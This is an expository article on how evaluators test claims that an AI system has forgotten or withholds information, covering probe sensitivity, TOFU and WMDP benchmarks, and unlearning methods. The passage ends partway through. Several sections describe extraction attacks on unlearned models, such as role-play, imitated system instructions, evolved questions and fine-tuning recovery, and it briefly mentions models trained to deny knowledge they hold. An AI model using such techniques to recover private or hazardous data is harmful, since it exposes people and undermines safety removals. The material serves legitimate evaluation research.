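# Testing for Absence: How Evaluators Check What an AI System Must Not Know or Reveal

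## What it takes to show that an AI system lacks or withholds information

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece, or token, at a time. Developers train it on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until it predicts the next token well. In the process, the weights come to encode many facts, including some that people want removed, such as a private person's telephone number, the text of a copyrighted novel, or technical details that would help someone make a dangerous virus. Companies also connect models to their own files, and a model might then show an employee a document that the employee isn't allowed to see.

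Developers, companies and regulators make negative statements about AI systems, for example that a model has forgotten a fact, that it never learned a hazardous skill, or that an assistant will not show the salary file to an intern. Each of these is an absence claim, a claim that given information is not in a system, or does not come out of it, under stated conditions. Evaluators test absence claims with probes. A probe is any procedure that tries to bring out or detect the information, from asking a plain question to retraining the model. Probes often find nothing. If someone concludes from this that the information is absent when it is in fact present or recoverable, the test has given them false assurance.

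### Where the information can sit

An AI system can hold information in several places besides the model's weights. The weights hold whatever training left there, in a form that nobody can read like the rows of a table. The prompt is the text in front of the model when it answers. It contains the user's question, the conversation so far and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the operator adds and the user does not see. Many products also use retrieval, in which software searches a document store and places the passages it finds in the prompt before the model answers. The store may hold most of a company's files. Some assistants also save notes about a user and load them into later conversations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a guide to investigating AI systems after an incident, adds to this list server logs and the traces that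 AI agents leave when they call other software, where a copy can survive after someone has deleted the original.

An administrator can delete a file from a document store and check that it is gone. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model's weights, but developers can remove the example from the training data and train a new model. The paper also points out that information removed from a model can remain in the system around it. For example, a filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman.

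### The four parts of an absence claim

Evaluators can test the claim that a model does not know X only if the claim specifies the information, the system, the tester's access and budget, and the leak rate that the claimant will tolerate.

The verdict can change with the information, the system, the opponent, and the tolerated rate of disclosure. The information might be one telephone number, a passage word for word, or the gist of a method. The system might be the weights alone or a finished product with filters and retrieval. The opponent might be a curious user with ten questions or a laboratory that has the weights and a month of computing time. If the tolerated rate is exactly zero, no amount of sampling can show that the system meets it.

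EDPB (2024), an opinion of the European Data Protection Board on AI models and personal data, comes close to specifying all four. It counts a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting data about people in the training set from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, are both "insignificant". The opponent is anyone using "all the means reasonably likely to be used". This standard is demanding, but it doesn't give testers the numerical tolerance they need.

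Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, decline to set a general number of queries because the acceptable risk depends on the content. A developer may not care if a stock phrase comes out on the first attempt, but may care very much if a credit card number comes out on the thousandth. They suggest estimating how many queries an attacker could make and ensuring that extraction would take more than that. The developer can then limit queries per user to keep attackers within that estimate.

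### Not there, not coming out, or coming out only to some

People who say that a system "doesn't have" some information may mean any of three things.

People who say that an AI system lacks or withholds information may mean one of three things. The first is that the system does not store the information. Taking out information it once stored is called removal. The second is suppression, where the system still stores the information but ordinary answers do not contain it. System prompts that forbid a topic and output filters are both forms of suppression. So, in most cases, is unlearning, the family of methods that change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not been trained on chosen data. The purest case is the secret-keeping model, which researchers train to use a piece of knowledge while denying that it has it. The third is that the system reveals the information only to users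 entitled to it, as when a workplace assistant checks each user's permissions before it retrieves a file.

A suppressed fact may still be in the model's weights, which matters legally if a statute calls for deletion. Less obviously, removing a person's data doesn't guarantee that the model won't reveal sensitive facts about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model from scratch without one person's records. The new model has still learned from many similar people, so if a user puts the person's address and demographic details in the prompt, it may correctly infer something about that person's health.

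The evidence needed depends on the claim. To test whether a system suppresses information, it is enough, in principle, to try hard to elicit it. Outputs are only indirect evidence that information has been removed, because removal is a claim about the system's internals. A claim that the system reveals information only to people entitled to it needs at least two testers. Suppose only the payroll department may see a salary file. An assistant that refuses everyone would pass a test in which an intern asks for the file, so someone in payroll must also ask for it and receive it.

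### What an empty search is worth

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers worked. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. A tester can try a sample, but it may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, but "never to show their absence". He proposed reasoning from the mechanism's structure instead of treating it as a black box.

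Language models have even more possible inputs to test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are vastly more possible strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Dijkstra's alternative of reasoning from the program's text is also only partly available, because nobody can yet read a large model's weights the way a programmer can follow a program line by line.

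An empty search is still worth something, and a short formula gives the amount. Let q be the chance, before the search, that the information is present. Let s be the chance that the probe finds it if it is present. Suppose for now that the probe never raises a false alarm. After an empty search the chance that the information is present is

(1 − s)q / ((1 − s)q + 1 − q)

If 50 of 100 systems hold the information (q = 0.5), a probe with s = 0.9 finds it in 45 of them and misses it in 5. The probe also finds nothing in the 50 systems without the information, so 5 of the 55 empty searches are wrong. The chance that a system holds the information after an empty search is therefore 9%. With s = 0.3, the probe misses 35 systems, and the chance is 35 in 85, or 41%, which is only slightly below the initial 50%.

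The result also depends on the starting figure. If a developer trained a model on the data and then tried to remove it, a sceptic might reasonably begin at q = 0.9. Then, even if the probe with s = 0.9 finds nothing, there is a 47% chance that the information is still there.

The hard part is estimating s, which testers seldom know and tend to guess too high. The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, shows how a wrong s can mislead searchers. The aircraft's two flight recorders each carried an acoustic beacon, and two ships listened for the beacons for 31 days without hearing anything. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (2014), Stone, Keller and colleagues describe how they later combined all the failed searches into one probability map, using the general form of the formula above. They assumed that the sensors had a 90% chance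 of detecting a working beacon in range and that a beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. Allowing for the chance that the two beacons would survive or fail together, they assigned the listening search s = 0.77. This removed most of the probability from every spot near the ships' tracks.

The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. When investigators recovered one of the beacons and connected it to a charged battery, it gave no signal. Stone and colleagues think that both beacons had failed in the crash, in which case the real s was close to zero. They had doubted the beacons enough to draw a second map that assumed failure, and the wreck lay in a high-probability part of it.

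More listening would not have helped. Seven searches with s = 0.3 are equivalent to one with s above 0.9 only if they are independent, and ships listening for a dead beacon all fail for the same reason. A tester who asks a model a thousand questions in one style has the same problem if developers have trained the model to deflect questions in that style.

### Counting clean trials

A tester who sees no leaks in n independent trials can estimate an upper bound on the leak rate. If each trial leaks with probability p, the chance of seeing no leaks is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the approximate upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the leak rate. This is known as the rule of three. For example, zero leaks in 300 trials is compatible with a leak rate of up to about 1%.

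Drug-safety researchers use the rule of three when a trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who pool medical trials, advises reviewers who find a report of "zero events" to ask how thorough the detection was, how many patients the trial followed, and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of patients. If a probe would miss a leak, even 300 clean trials with it don't show that there is no leak. The rule also gives an upper limit on how often an event occurs, not an estimate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that using it to assign frequencies can make an effect that nobody saw in the trials look more common than it is.

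For AI systems, the weakest assumptions are usually that the trials are independent and that they are a fair sample of the questions to come. The second may hold for ordinary users, but it fails when someone is searching for a question that will cause a leak. Suppose one phrasing in a million always makes a model recite a person's address. A tester who samples 300 phrasings at random will almost certainly see no leaks and report a leak rate of at most 1%, but an attacker who has found that phrasing will get the address every time.

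An attacker can extract withheld information through repeated attempts as well as clever ones. If a single try leaks with probability p, the chance of at least one leak in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a leak rate of 0.1%, a thousand tries give a 63% chance of success. To keep that chance below 5% over the same thousand tries, a developer needs a leak rate of about 0.005%. By the rule of three, showing a rate that low takes nearly 60,000 trials without a leak.

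Common tests fall far short of this. Many take one answer per question and use greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely token at every step. Hayes and colleagues gave Pythia 12B, an openly available model, the first 50 tokens of a training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. Greedy decoding reproduced 36 of them, diverged where the correct token was only the second most likely, and did not return to the original text. The usual test would count this text as not memorised. With ordinary random sampling, the same model produced the whole passage with probability 16.2% per try, so a user would need about six tries on average.

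*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the gap in scale between evaluations, which use hundreds or thousands of queries, and deployed models, which handle billions a day. Its method assigns each test query a probability of producing the bad output, even when no bad output has appeared. Because a few queries account for most of the risk, the method takes the ten highest probabilities, fits a line to how the extreme values grow with the number of queries, and extends it. Of its misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk. This improves on counting clean trials, but it assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, so it does not cover an attacker who adapts to the model's answers.

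### What the tester can reach

How large s can get depends a good deal on the access the developer gives the tester. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts testing techniques by the access each needs. Black-box testing uses only inputs and outputs. White-box testing also uses the weights and internal activity, and grey-box testing covers partial access in between. Four levels of access are worth distinguishing for absence claims.

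| Access | What the tester can do | What it adds to the search |
|---|---|---|
| Text only (black-box) | Send inputs and read answers | Direct questions, and indirect ones designed to get round refusals |
| Output probabilities (grey-box) | See how likely each token was | Measures rare leaks without waiting for one to happen |
| Internal activity (white-box) | Read and alter the numbers that pass through the network as it runs | Can detect information that the answers do not show |
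| Retraining (white-box) | Adjust the weights with further training | Checks whether supposedly removed knowledge returns |

A tester who sees only a model's text needs thousands of samples to notice that it leaks information 0.1% of the time. Hayes and colleagues show that a tester who also sees the output probabilities can use a single query to calculate the chance that the model produces a particular sequence of words.

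Retraining a model changes evaluators' conclusions most. Che and colleagues stress that the worst behaviour testers find by trying inputs is only a lower bound on the worst the model can do. They undid leading unlearning methods with 16 or fewer steps of further training, a process testers call recovery by fine-tuning.

Besides access to the model, testers need information about it and enough time. Casper and colleagues call access to the training data, documentation, source code and internal test results "outside-the-box" access. A tester who can search the training data may be able to establish in an afternoon whether it ever contained a particular document. On time, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less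 than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper also proposes three named levels that combine model access with information, to give a definite meaning to the European Union's requirement of "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outsiders' access still depended on the developer's discretion and was often limited to text.

Writers use "grey-box" in different ways. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses it to mean access to a deployed product's logs, system prompts and document stores, but not to the model's weights. This is the access to request when testing a claim about a workplace assistant, because the files the assistant draws on were never in the weights.

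### Positive controls and reference models

A tester can measure s instead of guessing it by running the same probe on a system known to hold the information and counting how often the probe finds it. This is called a positive control. The crews who searched for Flight 447 with sonar got one by luck when their instruments picked up oil drums on the ocean floor, so they knew the sonar would show small objects if any were there. The ships listening for the plane's beacons had no such way to check that the beacons were working.

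Evaluators also need a control that lacks the information. The formula for an empty search assumed that a system without the information never produces it, but real systems can guess correctly. The score of a reference model, a comparable model never trained on the information, shows what result to expect when the information is absent.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) provide figures for both in *Leak@k*. They compared a small open model trained on facts about invented authors with a version trained without the relevant facts and several versions put through unlearning. For each question, they drew 200 random answers and used a program to check whether each one implied the true answer. From these results, they estimated the chance that a user who draws between 1 and 128 answers gets at least one that implies the true answer. The table gives the average chance for 1 answer and for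 128.

| Model | 1 answer | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts (positive control) | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Never trained on them (reference model) | 16.9% | 62.2% |
| Unlearned with NPO, a common method | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| Unlearned with RULE, the method Reisizadeh and colleagues propose | 0.1% | 4.1% |

The positive control puts s at about 0.29 for a single answer and 0.89 for 128, very close to the two values used above, so asking each question once amounts to using the weak probe. But the reference model, which never saw the facts, gets 62% of the questions right at least once in 128 tries, presumably because many of them are guessable. An author's field of study, for example, comes from a fairly short list.

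Those false hits weaken the evidence whether or not a test recovers the fact. If the odds are even that a model was trained on a given fact, finding no hit in 128 answers lowers the chance that it was to 23%, compared with 10% under the simple formula. Finding a hit raises the chance only to 59%. Recovering a fact can therefore be nearly as weak a finding as failing to recover it, and a tester who sees the NPO model reach 74.5% should compare that with 62.2% rather than zero. Similarly, if fine-tuning brings the reference model up to the same score as the tested model, the extra training taught the answers rather than uncovering them.

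RULE's 4.1% is excellent evidence that the model does not reveal the facts under this kind of questioning. But it is an odd score for a model that lacks the facts, because such a model should give the right answer by chance about as often as the reference model does. Something is steering this model away from the right answers, which looks more like suppression than removal, though the scores alone are not enough to tell.

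Reference models are expensive because each one must be trained from scratch, and the cost is often prohibitive for the largest models. The developer must also decide what counts as "the information." Bogen and colleagues ask what a developer should leave out of the training data to get a model with no exposure to Spiderman. The developer should certainly leave out any copyrighted pictures it can find. Photographs of people in Spiderman costumes at Halloween are harder to decide about, and leaving out everything to do with comic books, spiders, red and blue would produce a model too different from the original to serve as a comparison.

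## Testing whether a model has forgotten fictional authors

A reference model is much easier to make if the facts are about invented authors, because a model can learn about these authors only from text that the researchers supply. *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), uses this idea and is now one of the most cited tests of unlearning.

The language model GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned two small open models, training the finished models a little further on all 4,000 pairs. To check that the models had learned the material, they used ROUGE, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's answer. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 before this training and 0.98 after it. Even before training on the fictional authors, the model produced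 about a third of the expected words, presumably because the answers are full sentences that repeat much of the question.

The authors that the model should forget make up the forget set, and the others make up the retain set. TOFU has forget sets of 1%, 5% and 10%, which contain 2, 10 and 20 authors and 40, 200 and 400 questions. A tester gets a reference model by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the retain set alone, which takes little compute because the models are small and the text is short.

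Invented facts can still be guessable. When first given a plain instruction to invent authors, GPT-4 gave most of them a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers". Maini and colleagues fixed this by supplying the birthplaces, birth years, genres and parents' occupations themselves. But they also told GPT-4 to derive each name from the author's birthplace, gender and birth year, so a model can guess part of the biography from the name.

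### How unlearning methods work

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, runs ordinary training in reverse on the forget set, so that the right next token becomes less probable. The method has no natural stopping point, and Maini and colleagues saw models produce gibberish after two passes through the data. Later methods are gentler, and Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on eight of them in *OpenUnlearning*. GradDiff combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimization) makes the forget-set answers less likely, but its effect weakens as they become less likely than they were in a frozen copy of the earlier model. SimNPO does the same without the frozen copy. AltPO also trains the model towards plausible false answers that the model itself has generated. RMU trains the model's internal activity instead of its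 answers, so that forget-set text produces activity close to a fixed random pattern and other text produces the same activity as before.

Prompt-based methods add something to the input without changing the model's weights. One of them, ICUL, inserts worked examples in which the forget-set question has a wrong answer. Another, SPUL, inserts a short run of learned numbers that steer the model away from the topic. Because the weights stay the same, both methods suppress the knowledge rather than remove it. Methods that change the weights may do either, and evaluators can find out which only by testing.

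### The Truth Ratio and Forget Quality

Someone who asks the model a question and reads the reply may see a refusal or a wrong answer while the right one is still nearly as probable. Maini and colleagues therefore look at the probabilities. For each forget-set question they take a reworded version of the right answer and five wrong answers built on the same template, and calculate

Truth Ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

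The exponent makes long and short answers comparable. The rewording matters because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data. The ratio is well below 1 when the model favours the right answer and near 1 when it does not.

Some Truth Ratios fall below 1 even in a model that never saw the authors, since some answers are guessable. So the tester compares the unlearned model's ratios with the reference model's, using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every value x, the test takes the share of questions with a Truth Ratio of at most x in each model, and D is the largest gap between the two shares. The test then uses D to calculate a p-value, the chance of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. This p-value is TOFU's Forget Quality.

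Forget Quality is a p-value, so a score of 0.999 means only that the test detected no difference, not that the model has forgotten 99.9% of the facts. The smallest difference the test can detect depends on the number of questions. With n questions for each model, the gap has to exceed about 1.36 × √(2/n) to give a p-value below 5%. The table shows this limit and the p-values Maini and colleagues obtained when they compared the reference model with two models whose state they knew.

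| Questions | Smallest detectable gap | p-value: taught everything, no unlearning | p-value: original model, taught no authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.30 | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.030 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

Suppose a model still retains 10 of the 40 answers perfectly and matches the reference model on the other 30. The gap cannot exceed 0.25, so the p-value is at least 0.165 and the model passes. The top right of the table shows the same p-value for a model that retains none of the answers. If a model retained 100 of 400 answers and the gap reached 0.25, the p-value would be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

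The last column shows the opposite error, in which the original model fails the test with 400 questions even though it never saw any of the authors. It differs from the reference model because it was not trained on the retain set or on this style of question. Forget Quality measures how closely a model resembles the reference model, and that depends on more than whether it knows the authors to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues also point out that a model that produces gibberish may give right and wrong answers equally low probabilities and so earn a high Forget Quality. They therefore report Forget Quality alongside Model Utility, which combines nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general knowledge.

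The Truth Ratio is a good probe under favourable conditions. Dorna and colleagues trained 30 models on the forget-set facts in various forms and 30 without them, then checked how well different scores told the two groups apart. Given one random model from each group, a slightly modified Truth Ratio ranked the pair correctly 95% of the time, and ROUGE did so 79% of the time. But none of those 60 models had undergone unlearning. Most unlearning methods lower the probabilities that the Truth Ratio uses, so its success may not carry over to unlearned models.

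The same experiments show that a model can score too high on forgetting. A higher score means less knowledge, and the reference model got 0.31 while GradDiff got 0.97. GradDiff ranks first of the eight methods on forgetting and utility alone, but last when the ranking also rewards similarity to the reference model under membership inference.

### Asking the same questions in other ways

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, asked whether models with a high Forget Quality would still reveal the facts under pressure. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods to copies of it. On the 40-question forget set, SimNPO reached a Forget Quality of 0.999, NPO and AltPO 0.919, and RMU 0.765. These scores differ less than they seem to, because with 40 questions the gap can only be a multiple of 1/40, and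 0.919 is the p-value for a gap of 5/40.

The two prompt-based methods did worse. SPUL's Forget Quality fell from 0.266 on 40 questions to 0.006 on 200 and 0.001 on 400, while ICUL's fell from 0.405 to 0.088 and 0.006. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these methods break down as the forget set grows, and they excluded both from the next stage. The p-values do not establish this, because the larger samples also made a moderate difference detectable. The formula implies that SPUL's gap was about 0.23 on 40 questions, 0.17 on 200 and 0.14 on 400, and that ICUL's shrank from 0.20 to 0.12. These shrinking gaps don't show improvement either, since chance alone produces larger gaps in small samples.

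In the attack stage, Gupta and colleagues used only the 40-question forget set, which covers two authors. A second language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote questions in eight classes and rewrote those that failed. A third model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

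| Class of question | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 75.0 | 80.0 | 77.5 | 87.5 |
| Appeal to authority or research | 82.5 | 82.5 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Imitation of system instructions | 87.5 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 87.5 |
| Direct question | 77.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 82.5 |
| Hypothetical framing | 80.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 82.5 |
| Completing a text | 72.5 | 77.5 | 75.0 | 95.0 |
| Multiple choice | 47.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
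| Structured reasoning | 60.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 82.5 |
| Average | 72.8 | 74.7 | 75.3 | 84.3 |

Gupta and colleagues' "unprotected base model", presumably the taught model before unlearning, scored 87.5%. On this measure, unlearning had lowered the score by only 3 to 15 percentage points. The same team's Microsoft Research post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (November 30, 2026), describes a gap between information that looks forgotten and information that resists recovery.

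They also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any pressure. Only 33 of 1,116 answers (2.95%) counted as leaks. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

### How much of the recovery is real

Gupta and colleagues print ten of the attacks in full. In one, the NPO model reproduces word for word a 27-word sentence about how the parents of the author Nikolai Abilov influenced his style. The AltPO model does the same with a sentence about Abilov's themes. These sentences are too specific to guess, and the printed questions do not contain them, so this information was certainly still in the weights of both models.

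The percentages are much less reliable. The "direct" class is essentially undisguised: it asks the original question and requests a full factual answer. It still scored between 77.5% and 82.5%, above the overall average for three of the four methods. Either these models leak when someone asks them plainly a few times, in which case the elaborate framings add little, or the scoring is too generous.

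There is good reason to doubt the judge's scores. One of the researchers read the ten printed answers without knowing the judge's verdicts and agreed with seven of them. The researcher found no leak in four of the answers, but the judge counted two of those as leaks. For one of the two, the correct answer was that the author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. The SimNPO model answered that they were an architect and a journalist, and the judge scored this 0.739. In the third disagreement, the model did reveal the fact, but the judge scored the answer 0.190, just under the threshold.

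Gupta and colleagues also defend the judge by noting that it agrees closely with ROUGE across all 1,280 answers (a correlation of 0.924). But ROUGE, like the judge, can give an answer a high score for matching the sentence template even if the fact is wrong. The wrong answer about the florist has 11 of the correct answer's 14 words in the right order, because only the occupations differ. The two measures will therefore agree whether or not an answer contains the correct fact.

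RMU has the highest success rate, 84.3%, but that figure looks particularly doubtful because all three RMU answers in the audit scored very close to the threshold, at 0.189, 0.213 and 0.214. Two of them wrongly describe Abilov as an expert on computer programming. The third says that his identity leads him to write diverse characters, which a model could infer from the wording of the question. The team chose the audit's ten cases by hand to cover a range of behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

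A model can also guess some answers correctly, which makes it harder to tell whether it has forgotten an author. Gupta and colleagues illustrate recovery from the SimNPO model with the birthplace of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which is Kuwait City. A model could guess this from his surname, which means "the Kuwaiti". Another of the audited successes is that he is male, which a model could also guess.

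An attack score for a reference model, which was never taught about the fictional authors, would show how much of this matters. Gupta and colleagues do not report one, though they needed a reference model's results to calculate Forget Quality and so could have run the test. Without that score, NPO's 72.8% is hard to interpret. If a reference model scored 20% under the same attacks, about 78% of the effect of the original teaching would have survived unlearning. If it scored 60%, the figure would be 47%. Both scores are plausible, since the reference model that Reisizadeh and colleagues tested scored 17% with one try and 62% with 128. Gupta and colleagues do not say how many retries each question received.

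The differences between methods and between classes are also uncertain, because each cell in the table is based on 40 questions. A score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 91%.

The translated questions have the opposite weakness, which is that they lack a positive control. Gupta and colleagues do not report how the model answered in the seven languages before unlearning. They taught it the authors in English, and a 3-billion-parameter model may never have been able to answer in Arabic or Hindi. They counted an answer as a leak if its ROUGE score was above 0.3, but they do not state whether they also translated the correct answers used for comparison. If those stayed in English, an answer in German would share names with them and an answer in Arabic script would share almost nothing, which would produce roughly the pattern that Gupta and colleagues found. Even if neither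 problem affected the results, finding no leaks in 40 questions is compatible with a leak rate of about 7%.

### Sampling many answers and evolving the questions

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) attacked a smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on the 400-question forget set. An attacking model writes 1,500 variants of a question, the unlearned model answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The attacking model then rewrites each of the 20 best variants many times, changing the low-scoring ones drastically and only polishing the high-scoring ones. This cycle repeats for up to five rounds, or 4,220 variants in all. For comparison, the researchers also asked the plain question once, and drew up to 1,000 random answers without adapting the question to the results. The figures are the percentage of the 400 facts for which at least one answer counted as a leak.

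| Method | Plain question | 1,000 answers | Evolved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 2.0 | 45.25 | 60.0 |
| NPO | 4.75 | 18.75 | 36.25 |
| AltPO | 1.5 | 13.25 | 30.0 |
| IdkDPO (trained to answer "I don't know") | 0.0 | 4.75 | 22.0 |
| IdkNLL (the same, by a simpler method) | 0.5 | 3.25 | 22.0 |
| RMU | 0.25 | 1.75 | 16.5 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 1.75 | 8.25 |

A tester who asked each question once would have found SimNPO and AltPO about equally safe, but drawing more answers shows a difference between them. SimNPO leaked 18.5% of the facts after 10 answers and 34.5% after 100. If every fact had the same chance of leaking on each try, 18.5% after 10 tries would imply about 87% after 100. The much slower rise means that some facts leak readily and most hardly at all. An average leak rate hides this variation, and it can be low even when a particular person's address leaks readily.

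Gupta and colleagues' figures look even stranger beside these results. Their direct question recovered 80% of the facts from SimNPO, while the plain question here recovered 2%. The two studies used different models, forget sets, training settings and numbers of tries, but their judges also differed greatly. Rybak and colleagues' judge treated answers scoring around 0.8 as not leaked, since they contained only traces of the fact, whereas Gupta and colleagues counted anything above 0.2 as a leak. The studies also ranked the methods differently, with RMU the leakiest of four in one and the second most resistant of seven in the other. Neither table alone is a sound basis for choosing an unlearning method.

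The stricter judge makes REBEL's figures more believable, although a search this long gives it many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts one answer in 10,000, 4,220 tries give a 34% chance of at least one false positive for a fact the model does not know. Rybak and colleagues checked a set of answers by hand and found no false positives among those scoring 0.95 or more. Ruling out an error rate of one in 10,000 would have taken about 30,000 checks without a false positive. GradDiff's low figure suggests that false positives are not overwhelming, but a badly damaged model would also give the judge fewer plausible wrong answers to accept.

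The attacking model sees the correct answer while it writes its questions. This makes the search efficient and suits a tester who wants to know whether the information is still there, but a successful question may contain a hint that supplies part of the answer. Rybak and colleagues argue that no question should reliably extract a fact from a model that has forgotten it. That holds only if the fact is hard to guess and the question does not give it away. Trying the successful questions on a reference model that never saw the facts would help distinguish remembered answers from guessed or hinted ones, but they report no such test. It would be easy to do, because Dorna and colleagues have published more than 450 TOFU models, including ones that never saw the 400 facts.

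Knowing the answer also gives the tester an advantage over a real intruder. Someone who draws 1,000 answers about a stranger's parents without knowing the truth still has to work out which answer to believe. Finding the correct answer through repeated sampling is therefore stronger evidence that a model retains a fact than that an outsider could learn it.

### Whether passing the test amounts to privacy

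In October 2026, Lizzo and Heck argued in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* that a pass on a fixed set of questions should never count as a privacy guarantee. They call what TOFU measures "behavioural forgetting" and contrast it with "inaccessibility", which means nobody can recover the information by any of a stated range of routes, such as a paraphrase, a translation, another script, a disguised question or retraining. They propose that benchmarks test three levels in turn: the original questions, the same questions in other forms, and deliberate attempts at recovery.

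Their evidence comes from a version of TOFU in five languages. Fluent reviewers checked 400 examples in each translation and passed between 93% and 99% of them. Lizzo and Heck applied their own unlearning method, UNLEARN, to Llama 3 with the 400-question forget set, and counted a Forget Quality above 0.1 as a pass. In English the method scored 0.257. This is better evidence of forgetting than NPO's 0.919 in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, because 0.257 on 400 questions means a gap of only about 0.07, while NPO's score on 40 questions means a gap of 0.125.

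After unlearning in English, the model also passed the forgetting test in Spanish, Italian, and Hindi written in Latin letters, but it failed in Hindi written in its own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the others. Lizzo and Heck trace this to the model's weights, where they find one component that the languages share and smaller ones specific to each language. Removing the shared component caused forgetting in all the languages, while removing a language-specific one mainly affected that language.

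These results show that a test result in one language may not hold in another. They do not show that anyone could extract the facts in Hindi, which would require answers that contain those facts. A failed Kolmogorov-Smirnov test means that the Truth Ratios differ from the reference model's, and unlearning could cause that by damaging the model's Hindi, even if no usable knowledge remains. Lizzo and Heck do report that the models' general performance varied considerably between languages.

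They consider the objection that broad testing is expensive and that a fixed benchmark is a reasonable working standard. They reply that such a benchmark supports only the narrower claim that a model succeeded on that benchmark. This seems right, even without the Hindi result. The 27-word sentence produced by a model with a Forget Quality of 0.919 is better evidence for it.

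## Testing whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge from the weights

Evaluators get clean controls by using fictional authors, but a model learns about those authors in a few passes of fine-tuning. It learns about pathogens and computer break-ins during pretraining, the long first stage of training, where the same fact can appear in many wordings and among much harmless material on biology and computing. An unlearning method that works on the fictional authors may therefore fail on hazardous knowledge. The difference between removal and suppression also matters more with such knowledge. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can retrain the model to try to recover what was suppressed, and the developer can no longer put a filter in front of the model.

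### WMDP and the 25% score

The usual test is WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and 1,987 about cybersecurity, plus a chemistry section. It is a proxy because it measures knowledge of a subject in place of the ability to do harm with it. The 2024 paper that introduced WMDP also introduced the unlearning method RMU.

Testers usually count the most probable of the letters A, B, C and D as the model's answer, so a refusal in words doesn't affect the score. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports that RMU lowered the biology score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 64.4% to 29.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

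Random guessing scores about 25%, so people understandably read this result as success. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, it scores k + (1 − k)/4. By that formula, the share Zephyr knew fell from 53% to 7%, while its general knowledge barely declined.

The formula treats wrong answers as guesses made for lack of knowledge. But a model that always chose C would also score about 25%, whatever knowledge it had. RMU has a similar effect. Łucki and colleagues observed that RMU models produce gibberish when given hazardous text. A score near 25% shows that the choice of letter no longer depends on the right answer, which would happen if the knowledge had been removed or if the model could no longer answer properly.

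A model that lacks the hazardous knowledge may still score above the 25% expected from random guessing, because even someone who has never studied virology can sometimes rule out a badly worded or implausible option. Evaluators can find the true figure only by testing a reference model that lacks the knowledge. The best candidates are models whose developers filtered out the hazardous text before training or confined what the model learned from it to a removable part.

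### Ranking the written-out answers

A tester can drop the answer letters from a multiple-choice question and calculate the probability the model assigns to the full text of each option. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* and concluded that most of the unlearning methods they tested "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

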